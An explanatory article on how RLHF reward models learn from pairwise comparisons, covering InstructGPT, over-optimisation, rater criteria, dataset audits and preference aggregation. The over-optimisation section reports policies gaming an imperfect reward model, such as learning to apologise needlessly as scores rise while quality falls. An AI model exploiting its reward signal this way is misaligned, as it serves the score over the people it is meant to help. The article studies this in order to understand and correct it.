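# Limits of RLHF reward models for open-ended preferences: helpfulness, safety, factual correctness and taste

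## How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward learned from people's judgements. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, such as giving advice or telling a story. They collect comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In each pairwise comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these marks, usually by giving each response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

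Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to summarising text. The version most people now have in mind comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions.

### The three steps in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step procedure, with a separate dataset for each step.

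OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations (good responses to prompts) and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model already followed instructions to some degree, and the later training stages built on it.

Raters next compared responses to about 33,000 prompts, ranking between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, a version of GPT-3 that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. A reward model that outputs only a number, with no written reasoning, is called a scalar reward model. The longer preprint of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model overfitted in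 a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training batch.

The last step is optimisation against the learned score. The model under training, which the literature calls the policy, receives about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The team also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the supervised model. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability. Written out, the policy maximises

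average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(policy, supervised model),

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Raters take no part in this last step. Developers can collect comparisons of the improved policy's responses and fit a new reward model to them, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons were of responses from the supervised models. The procedure worked well when measured by rater preference, which it is designed to satisfy. Raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

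### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices and the policy needs numbers. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

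Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the data with a pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the second answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer an invented score of 2 and the Zuma answer an invented score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model assigns a probability of about 73% to the choice the person made.

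Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices more probable. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training lowers its average over all pairs. In the example the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Had the rater chosen Zuma, the loss would have been −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the gap would have been almost three times as strong, because the size of the correction is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer one response to another, a perfectly fitted gap between the two settles at about 1.

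That gap measures how predictable the choice is, not how much better one response is. Nearly everyone will pick a paragraph without a typo over the same paragraph with one, so a well-fitted model gives that pair a large gap, although the difference hardly matters. The comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. The Ramaphosa answer is more up to date than its rival, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the reward model cannot learn from one comparison which of these features led the rater to choose it. It can learn this only from many pairs, and only if the features don't always appear together.

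### Scores without a zero point

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the predicted probability. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, since each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues express this in statistical terms by saying that pairwise data identify only differences in reward.

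The zero point is therefore a convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Other researchers set zero at the average score of responses from the model they start from. Either choice is fine for training. In best-of-n sampling, a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which response that is. It doesn't change the ideal solution of the penalised objective either. That solution gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the supervised model times e^(r/τ). The constant multiplies all of these products by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to one.

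A reward model's score ranks responses to the same prompt and does not measure absolute quality. If both responses to a medical question are dangerous, the rater still marks one as better, and the comparison is recorded just as it would be if both were excellent. The comparisons therefore don't justify a rule such as "show the user anything that scores above zero". They also don't justify concluding that a poem with a score of 3 is better than a tax explanation with a score of 1, because no rater compared the two.

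### One prompt, one response, one reward

Ouyang and colleagues set up the reinforcement learning as a bandit problem. The training program draws a prompt at random, the policy responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. If the user would have come back with a complaint, or found a week later that the advice was wrong, that does not affect the reward.

The comparisons behind the score are also stateless, meaning that the rater sees only the prompt and the responses, and doesn't know who asked, their history with the assistant or what followed. The InstructGPT preprint acknowledges that raters could misread what a user intended, because they did not write most of the prompts themselves.

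A stateless reward model can still read earlier turns of a conversation if the prompt contains them, and so can the rater. Contractors classed 8.4% of the user-submitted prompts in the InstructGPT comparison data as chat. If a prompt contains six turns about a wedding speech, the rater can see whether a new draft contradicts something the user said in the second turn, but not that the same user asked for a speech last month and cut every joke out of it. Statelessness is separate from the bandit set-up, since a developer could keep one-prompt episodes and still collect the comparisons from the users who wrote the prompts.

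### Over-optimisation

A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters' judgement, and a policy trained hard against it ends up exploiting its errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained on such scores is rewarded for apologising even when there is nothing to apologise for. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

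Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in the InstructGPT setting. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model play the part of the raters and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised policies against those. The gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed the curve

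R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, and pushing further makes the responses worse. Their main explanation for the fall is that optimisation produces responses unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the score goes on rewarding length past the point where length helps.

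Some errors don't do this kind of damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks responses perfectly. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the dangerous error is scoring a bad response above the best one.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in the raters' place and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fits some of their runs about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but under either one each tenfold increase in data adds no more than the one before it. Both experiments treat a model's labels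 as the truth, so they cannot detect a second gap that Gao and colleagues point out, which is that raters' labels can differ from what people really want.

### What preference accuracy shows

The usual test of a reward model is its preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response people chose. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it on pairs unseen in training and counts a tied score as half a success. Random guessing would score 50%. Preference accuracy measures what the reward model was trained to do, and a developer can compute it in minutes without training a policy or hiring anyone new.

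The InstructGPT team split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The InstructGPT preprint reports an accuracy of 72.4% in predicting the choices of raters who were in the training data and 69.6% for raters who were not. These figures need to be compared with how often the raters agreed with one another, which was only 72.6% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual rater about 73% of the time if disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs of responses, and about 84% if it is spread evenly over all of them.

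High accuracy on test pairs does not guarantee that a reward model is a good target for optimisation. Accuracy records only which response scored higher, so a narrow misranking and a large overestimate of a terrible response each count as one error. The overestimate is more harmful in optimisation, which steers the policy towards high-scoring responses. The test pairs also come from existing models, whereas the policy will move towards responses that no rater has seen. Finally, accuracy measures agreement with the raters, so if they preferred a fluent falsehood, a reward model that prefers it too is counted as correct.

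*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in use. The reward model must pick the one acceptable response out of four, so chance is 25%. In most categories, checks of the responses determine which one is acceptable, rather than people's preferences. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses. The link was much weaker for PPO training, which was tested with 17 reward models. Those across a wide middle range of benchmark scores produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers produced poor ones because they were derived from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

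The best reward model on the benchmark scored 84.1% overall, but its accuracy varied widely by task. It picked out the on-topic response 98.4% of the time, but managed only 66.3% when the task was to check a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter u. A single score per response and a single accuracy figure per reward model both cover very different abilities. People who build or judge a reward model therefore need to know which qualities its score can be trusted to measure, as well as how accurate it is overall.

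## Choosing what raters judge, and what the standard datasets leave out

A reward model can learn to score a quality only if that quality affects the choices in its training data. Whether it does depends on what developers tell raters to look for, which prompts and responses the raters see, and what they know about the person who asked. OpenAI published part of its instructions to raters for InstructGPT, and several later datasets use a similarly short list of criteria.

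### The three criteria in InstructGPT

A criterion is a quality that developers tell raters to judge. OpenAI's three criteria were that a response should be helpful, truthful and harmless. An earlier proposal for language assistants used "honest" instead of "truthful", but honesty means that a model's statements match its beliefs, and the team had no way to find out what GPT-3 believed. A rater can at least try to check whether a statement is true.

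Being helpful meant following the user's intention and helping them with their task. OpenAI's examples included writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly, not taking "football" to mean American football, and not rambling. If an instruction was too confusing, the response was supposed to ask for clarification.

Being truthful meant giving accurate information and not misleading anyone. A summary should contain only information from the source text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should reject the premise, and an evasive answer counts as misleading.

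Harmlessness covered physical, psychological and social harm to people, and damage to property, the environment and institutions. Raters were told to mark down insults to particular groups, threats, bad real-world advice, and unrequested sexual or violent content.

These criteria often conflict, so OpenAI told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness count for more than helpfulness on most tasks. A rater should still prefer the more helpful response if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. For example, if a user wants a plan for a weekend in Lisbon, the rater should prefer a detailed itinerary that gets a museum's closing time wrong by half an hour to a correct list of three sights. But if the user asks about a drug dose, the rater should prefer a correct answer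 to a fuller one with a small error.

For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to imagine a customer assistant trying to help them with the task, and to choose the response they would rather receive. This gives raters a shared standard, but it suits some requests better than others. One of OpenAI's published example prompts sets up Marv, a chatbot that answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically. Asked how many pounds are in a kilogram, Marv complains about the question before giving the number. A rater can check the number in Marv's next reply. Humour counts only under the broad criterion of following the user's intention, and OpenAI's examples of helpfulness don't mention it.

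### Different priorities in training and evaluation

These published instructions come from InstructGPT's final evaluation, in which raters compared the finished models, not from the labelling of its training data. Raters labelling the training data treated helpfulness as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model learned from their choices. OpenAI then tested the result with raters who put helpfulness last.

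*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that putting harmlessness first would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse, a question the team left for later work. Different applications carry different risks, so the team thought developers should probably be able to adjust what a model refuses. It also worried that a model trained to refuse would start turning down innocuous requests. Because training did not put harmlessness first, InstructGPT in most cases followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

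Even a minor instruction to raters can affect how the trained model behaves. OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. The team suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to favor it.

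The team also revised its instructions during the project, so different parts of the dataset may reflect different versions. Anyone judging a reward model should ask for the instructions raters followed when labelling its training data, including any revisions, because evaluation instructions can give the wrong idea of what the score rewards.

### The rating form and the prompts

OpenAI also had raters fill in a twelve-field form about individual responses. Raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions. Four questions covered how well the response performed the task: whether it failed to follow the instruction, met any explicit constraint, made up facts (hallucination), or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Five covered harm: sexual content, violent content, encouraging or failing to discourage violence or self-harm, denigrating a protected class,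 and giving harmful advice. The last two covered whether the response expressed an opinion or a moral judgement.

The form has no field for whether a response is original, well styled, funny or moving, or whether it suits the person who asked for it. Raters could let these qualities affect their ranking and overall rating, and probably sometimes did, but the form doesn't record when.

These omissions matter more because most of the user-submitted prompts in the comparison data were open-ended. Contractors sorted these prompts by type. Generation, meaning requests to write something new, made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, or about 57% together. Classification and question answering came to only about 18%. The InstructGPT team used these figures to criticise academic language benchmarks for favouring tasks that a program can score over the tasks customers bring. The rating form has a similar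 bias, since most of its questions are about errors and harms.

Some generation tasks, such as expanding bullet points into an email, hardly involve taste, but others depend on it. OpenAI's examples include a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, rap lyrics about a news article, and a creative advertisement aimed at parents. Some users wanted ten science fiction books to read next, or five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career. The best answer depends on which books the person has already read, or why they lost their enthusiasm, which the prompts don't mention.

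### Who the raters were and what they could not see

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers checked how often the candidates agreed with them. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. The test selected people who were careful with sensitive material and agreed with the researchers, but it did not directly test whether they could tell good prose from bad. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

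To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label per comparison in most cases, so the data cannot show whether a second rater would have chosen differently on those pairs.

Raters wrote about a fifth of the reward model's training prompts, and the other 26,584 came from customers. The customer prompts often gave raters little text from which to infer what the customer wanted. Half of all the training prompts were no longer than 64 tokens, or about 50 words. OpenAI asked raters to skip prompts whose task was very unclear and, generally, those they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible, but the comparisons therefore underrepresent unclear and specialised requests.

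Raters also could not see where a response would end up. The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out OpenAI's models, and many of these customers were building products for other people. The team acknowledged that customers and their users can want different things. For example, a company may want to maximise the time users spend on its platform, while its users may not want this.

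Under OpenAI's definition of helpfulness, a response should not assume anything beyond the prompt and facts about the world unless the task calls for it. A letter to Socrates may invent its own setting, but a polite reply to an email should not claim that the user can't make it and is free next weekend instead. This rule suits a stateless comparison, because the model has no information about when the user is free. But if a later assistant can read the user's calendar and the user is free next weekend, the same sentence is what the user needs. A rater who sees only the email and the reply cannot tell personal knowledge from invention, and a reward model trained on that rater's choices may learn to mark down both.

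### Why OpenAI kept the criteria narrow

Early in the project, OpenAI asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful". It dropped this question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph is harmful coming from a chatbot but useful to someone training a toxicity detector. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones that raters could answer from the text alone, such as whether the response contains violent content. It had replaced honesty with truthfulness for much the same reason.

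This reasoning also explains why asking raters "does this suit the person who asked?" would have been of little use, because they had no information to answer it. It doesn't explain why humour and style were left out, since raters can easily report whether a text amuses them. But their answers might not hold for anyone else, and because most comparisons had only one rater, the team could not have measured how much people agreed.

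The team claimed only to have aligned a model with a specific group of people for a specific application, not to have captured human preferences in general. It said it had chosen, for simplicity, to aim for the user's inferred intention. It also suggested training models that could represent the preferences of different groups, and pointed out that raters could edit or criticise responses instead of just comparing them.

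Narrow criteria are reasonable in a first experiment with a stated purpose. They become a problem when developers use the data for other purposes, as they often do. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) note in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that developers would ideally collect new comparisons for each application, but often train reward models on a few public datasets instead.

### What later datasets ask for

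*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes one of the most widely used of these datasets, for which Anthropic, an AI company, instead mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *Constitutional AI* (2022) adds that Anthropic collected the two kinds of comparison separately. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in one task, and in the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, which is known as red teaming, and chose the more harmless response. Raters never had to weigh the two criteria against each other, so they didn't need a trade-off rule. The open definitions leave some room for taste, since a crowdworker may consider a witty answer more helpful, but the dataset doesn't record whether anyone did.

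Other datasets judge several aspects of quality separately. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. HelpSteer has 10,459 single-turn prompts, with responses that people judged on criteria including helpfulness, coherence and complexity. UltraFeedback has more than a million judgements on about 250,000 conversations, covering criteria including helpfulness, honesty and verbosity. Separate judgements let a developer see that a response did well on helpfulness but badly on coherence. However, UltraFeedback's judgements come from OpenAI's GPT-4, so they reflect people's tastes only as far as GPT-4's judgements match people's.

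A more recent dataset is Community Alignment (2025), which Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyse in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. The dataset's raters started conversations with their own questions about matters involving their values, then compared four responses that a language model had written to reflect diverse values. The dataset shows which choices came from the same rater, and some raters explained their choices in writing.

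| Dataset | Who judged | Criteria | What it adds | What remains absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors | Helpful, truthful, harmless | Written definitions and a trade-off rule | Originality, style, humour, emotional effect, fit to the person |
| Anthropic's helpful/harmless data (2022) | Crowdworkers | Helpful or harmless, in separate tasks | Red-teaming prompts; raters' own reading of the terms | Separate judgements of the same five qualities |
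| HelpSteer (2023) | People | Helpfulness, coherence and complexity, among others | Separate judgements of separate qualities | Originality, humour, emotional effect, fit to the person |
| UltraFeedback (2024) | GPT-4 | Helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, among others | Scale; honesty as a separate judgement | The same four qualities, and people's own judgements |
| Community Alignment (2025) | People who started the conversations | The rater's own preference | Responses that differ in values; rater identity; some written reasons | Separate judgements of originality, humour and emotional effect |

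The last column lists qualities that raters were not asked to judge. Raters may still have cared about them, and researchers have to study the raters' choices to find out.

### Omission by instruction and omission by sampling

Movva and colleagues describe the making of a comparison dataset as a product of three probabilities:

P(prompt) × P(response A, response B | prompt) × P(choice | prompt, response A, response B).

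Someone writes a prompt, models generate two responses, and a rater chooses between them. Any of these steps can leave a quality such as humour out of the data. If one response is funny and the other isn't, but the developers told raters to judge only accuracy, the instructions exclude humour. Sampling can also exclude it, if no prompt calls for a joke or both responses are always equally solemn. Better instructions cannot fix the sampling problem, because raters cannot show a preference for humour when neither response is funnier than the other.

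Judging how well a response fits the user is a further problem, because the formula has no term for the user. Even if a developer varied the responses widely and told raters to consider the user's needs, raters in a stateless comparison would have to guess those needs.

### Value Imprint: an audit of topics

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find out what these datasets contain in *Value Imprint*. They searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for work on human values and grouped what they found under seven headings. Five researchers first labelled the same 200 items to check their agreement, which was high (0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset.

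Information seeking (requests for facts of immediate practical use) made up 37.0% of the items, and knowledge for its own sake made up 30.8%. Duty and accountability made up 9.5%, and civility 7.6%. The least common were empathy (6.1%), well-being (5.9%), and justice and rights (3.1%).

Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to three full datasets: Anthropic's, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with responses. In a check of 500 classifications, people agreed with it 84% of the time. The shares for three of the headings were:

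| Dataset | Knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chosen responses | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| Anthropic, rejected responses | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |
| WebGPT | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |

In the two Anthropic rows, the chosen and rejected responses have almost the same shares, so the figures show what the conversations were about and very little about whether raters prefer knowledge to justice. This may be partly because both versions of an item begin with the same prompt and the classifier read only the first 128 tokens, which in a long conversation could leave out the responses that differ. For the other two datasets, the researchers classified only one response per prompt, so chosen and rejected responses can't be compared. *Value Imprint* is good evidence of omission by sampling, because it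 shows that a reward model trained on these datasets is trained on few conversations in which justice or empathy is at stake.

The categories are also rough. The researchers filed a question about where to get a flu vaccination under information seeking, and a question about the fastest way to lose ten pounds under well-being. The classifier was noticeably worse at recognising empathy and well-being than the other five categories, so its counts for these two are less reliable. The seven categories don't include beauty, humour or originality, so the published shares don't show how much of these the datasets contain.

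### What raters reward without being asked

Movva and colleagues avoided fixed categories. Their method represents each response in a pair as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, for example "uses emojis". These steps don't use the raters' choices, so they show which differences a dataset can measure.

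The last step estimates which of these differences raters favoured:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, z is how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and α is a constant. If β is positive, raters tended to favour the feature in responses of equal length. The team applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

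The clearest evidence on sampling comes from comparing Community Alignment with PRISM, the dataset that supplied the earlier question about South Africa's president. Raters received the same instruction in both. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted for diverse values, and they differ mainly in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps. Reward models trained on the two datasets would therefore learn about different things.

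Raters' taste also affects their choices when it isn't a criterion, but the direction varies between datasets. Flippant jokes in place of serious advice made a response more likely to win in data from Reddit and from LMArena, a website where visitors vote on competing models' answers, but less likely to win in Anthropic's data. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. A reward model may therefore score humour higher or lower even though nobody decided that it should. However, these results concern jokes that replace advice, and raters might feel differently about a good answer that is also funny.

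The meaning of "helpful" is just as flexible. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward humility. In Anthropic's data, where raters used their own idea of helpfulness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered a response's predicted chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. Developers who combine datasets because both are labelled "helpfulness" may be mixing opposite preferences about hedging.

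Some apparent preferences reflect quirks of the dataset rather than what raters value. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts where it came up. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant.

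These findings are all correlations, and the features leave a good deal unexplained. On average, they achieve about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. They are somewhat related to the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, 60% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

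*Inverse Constitutional AI* audits a dataset more simply, by condensing it into a short list of written principles and testing whether a language model that follows them can reproduce the raters' choices. Such a list is easier to read than 32 features, but it can miss preferences. In their own comparison, Movva and colleagues found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences with their method as with the list. One that the list missed was a strong preference among LMArena voters for responses that comply with harmful requests.

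An audit can also guide repairs. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that showed this preference most clearly. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, up from 8.9%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. This worked because the dataset already contained both refusals and harmful answers, and only the choices between them were wrong.

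If the responses never differ in the quality of interest, relabelling them achieves nothing and the developer has to generate new ones. Variety alone is not enough. Shen and colleagues found that paired responses are much more alike in Anthropic's data, which came from models of a single family, than in UltraFeedback. When they trained reward models only on dissimilar pairs, the smallest model often improved, but those with a billion parameters or more hardly changed. A developer who wants a score for humour needs pairs in which one response is funnier than the other, and can check for this by reading a few hundred pairs before paying raters.

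## Turning many raters' choices into one score

The comparisons in a dataset come from many raters, who often disagree. Developers usually pool the choices and fit one score to them. This score reflects how often people choose one response over another, but not who made each choice or how much it mattered to them.

### A 58% majority made of two groups

Suppose users ask for feedback on a short story. Response A is blunt and response B is gentle. In one group, which makes up 60% of users, each person prefers A with probability 0.9. In the other 40%, each person prefers A with probability 0.1. A randomly chosen user therefore prefers A with probability

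0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The Bradley–Terry model fits this 58–42 split with a score gap of log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Fitted to each group separately, it would give gaps of about +2.2 and −2.2, so the pooled gap represents a mild preference for bluntness that neither group has.

A reward model with no information about the user has to rank the two responses the same way for everyone. Its best option is to favour A, which matches 58% of choices. A model given the user's group can reach 90%. Collecting more comparisons won't raise the 58%, because the first model would still lack information about the user.

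The pooled data would look the same if every user preferred A with probability 0.58, and then knowing the user would not help. Asking more raters about the same pair doesn't distinguish the two cases, since 58% of them will choose A either way. The developer needs several choices from the same person, so the dataset has to record which rater made each choice, as Community Alignment does.

Training the policy can make the majority's advantage much larger, depending on τ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. If the supervised model writes A and B equally often and τ is 1, the ideal policy writes A 58% of the time. If τ is 0.1, it writes A about 96% of the time, so the users who like gentle feedback almost always get the blunt response.

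### When the minority has more at stake

Now suppose that users ask for a birthday message to their father. Response A has a joke about his age and B doesn't. For 60% of users the joke is a small improvement, worth 1 unit. For the other 40%, whose fathers are seriously ill, it makes the message much worse, at a cost of 10 units. If everyone chooses what is better for them, 60% choose A and the pooled score ranks A first. But the average effect of choosing A over B is

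0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4,

so average welfare favours B. If the joke cost the 40% only a tenth of a unit, the average would be +0.56 and A would be the better choice, yet raters would make exactly the same choices.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method that uses only raters' choices can always rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on users' choices makes it mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some low-income users may not find out how they could afford college.

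Averaging raters' preferences requires a common unit for different people's gains and losses, and it gives the most weight to whoever feels most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer might still want to override the majority when the minority faces a serious loss, but the raters' choices alone don't show when it does.

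### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It includes the rater's identity, income and passing mistakes. It can also include the criterion the rater was asked to apply, as when a developer merges Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without marking which is which.

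Their main result is that a pooled score ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of being preferred to the responses in the set:

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum over all b of P(a preferred to b),

where n is the number of responses. Ties count as half, and so does the comparison of a response with itself.

The result holds if there is a fixed set of responses, the comparisons are unlimited and cover all pairs equally often, and the model is free to give each response any score. The argument has four steps:

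1. The data contain only the share of choices that a wins against each b. The hidden context has already been averaged out.
2. At the best fit, changing the score of a slightly no longer lowers the loss. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this means that the win probabilities the model predicts for a, added up over all its rivals, equal the observed shares added up in the same way.
3. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total. It has a better predicted chance against every third response, and a better than even chance against the lower-scoring one.
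4. The predicted totals equal the observed totals, so the response with the higher score also has the higher observed total, and therefore the higher Borda count.

When only two responses exist, this is simply majority rule. With three, the outcome can be surprising. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a numerical example, which here becomes three drafts of a wedding speech:

| Draft | Value to users | Average value | Borda count |
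|---|---|---|---|
| Full of jokes | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| Warm | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Plain | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The draft full of jokes has the highest average value, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer the warm draft to the plain one, which gives the warm draft the highest Borda count. The fitted scores are about 1.17 for the warm draft, 1.03 for the joke draft and 0 for the plain draft. The model therefore predicts that 46% of users prefer the joke draft to the warm one, but 60% do.

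A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* explains that Borda count can fail to pick a Condorcet winner, and that the usual RLHF objectives inherit this flaw. If the developer removes the plain draft from the example, the draft with jokes wins 60 to 40. So the order of the two leading drafts depends on whether the dataset includes a third draft that only one user in ten likes best.

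Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, people who love the jokes could help their favourite draft by ranking the plain draft above the warm one. If slightly more than a tenth of all raters did this, the draft with jokes would come first. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users who rate a product they rely on might.

Pooling is less of a problem when hidden context affects all responses in the same way. If each response's value varies around its average independently and with the same distribution across raters, then under mild conditions Borda count ranks responses by average value. Three explanations of compound interest might come close to meeting this condition, but the wedding speeches don't, because people disagree far more about the jokes than about the plain draft.

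Real reward models don't fully meet the conditions of the theorem. They are trained on only a few responses to each prompt and have to generalise to new prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect more data. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted scores closely followed Borda count, but the setup was simple, with options along a single line. The theorem shows what kind of error to look for, but it can't predict how a particular reward model will rank two responses.

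### Ties and cycles

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so developers have to drop ties or convert them. Suppose four out of ten raters prefer A, one prefers B and five see no difference. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 80% of the choices and the gap between their scores is about 1.39, which looks like a clear win even though half the raters saw no difference. If each tie counts as half a vote for each response, A wins 65% and the gap is about 0.62.

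A single score also can't represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The three responses have the same Borda count, so they get the same score, and the model predicts an even split on every pair.

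### What agreement rates show

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models matched the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of raters left out of that data 69.6% of the time.

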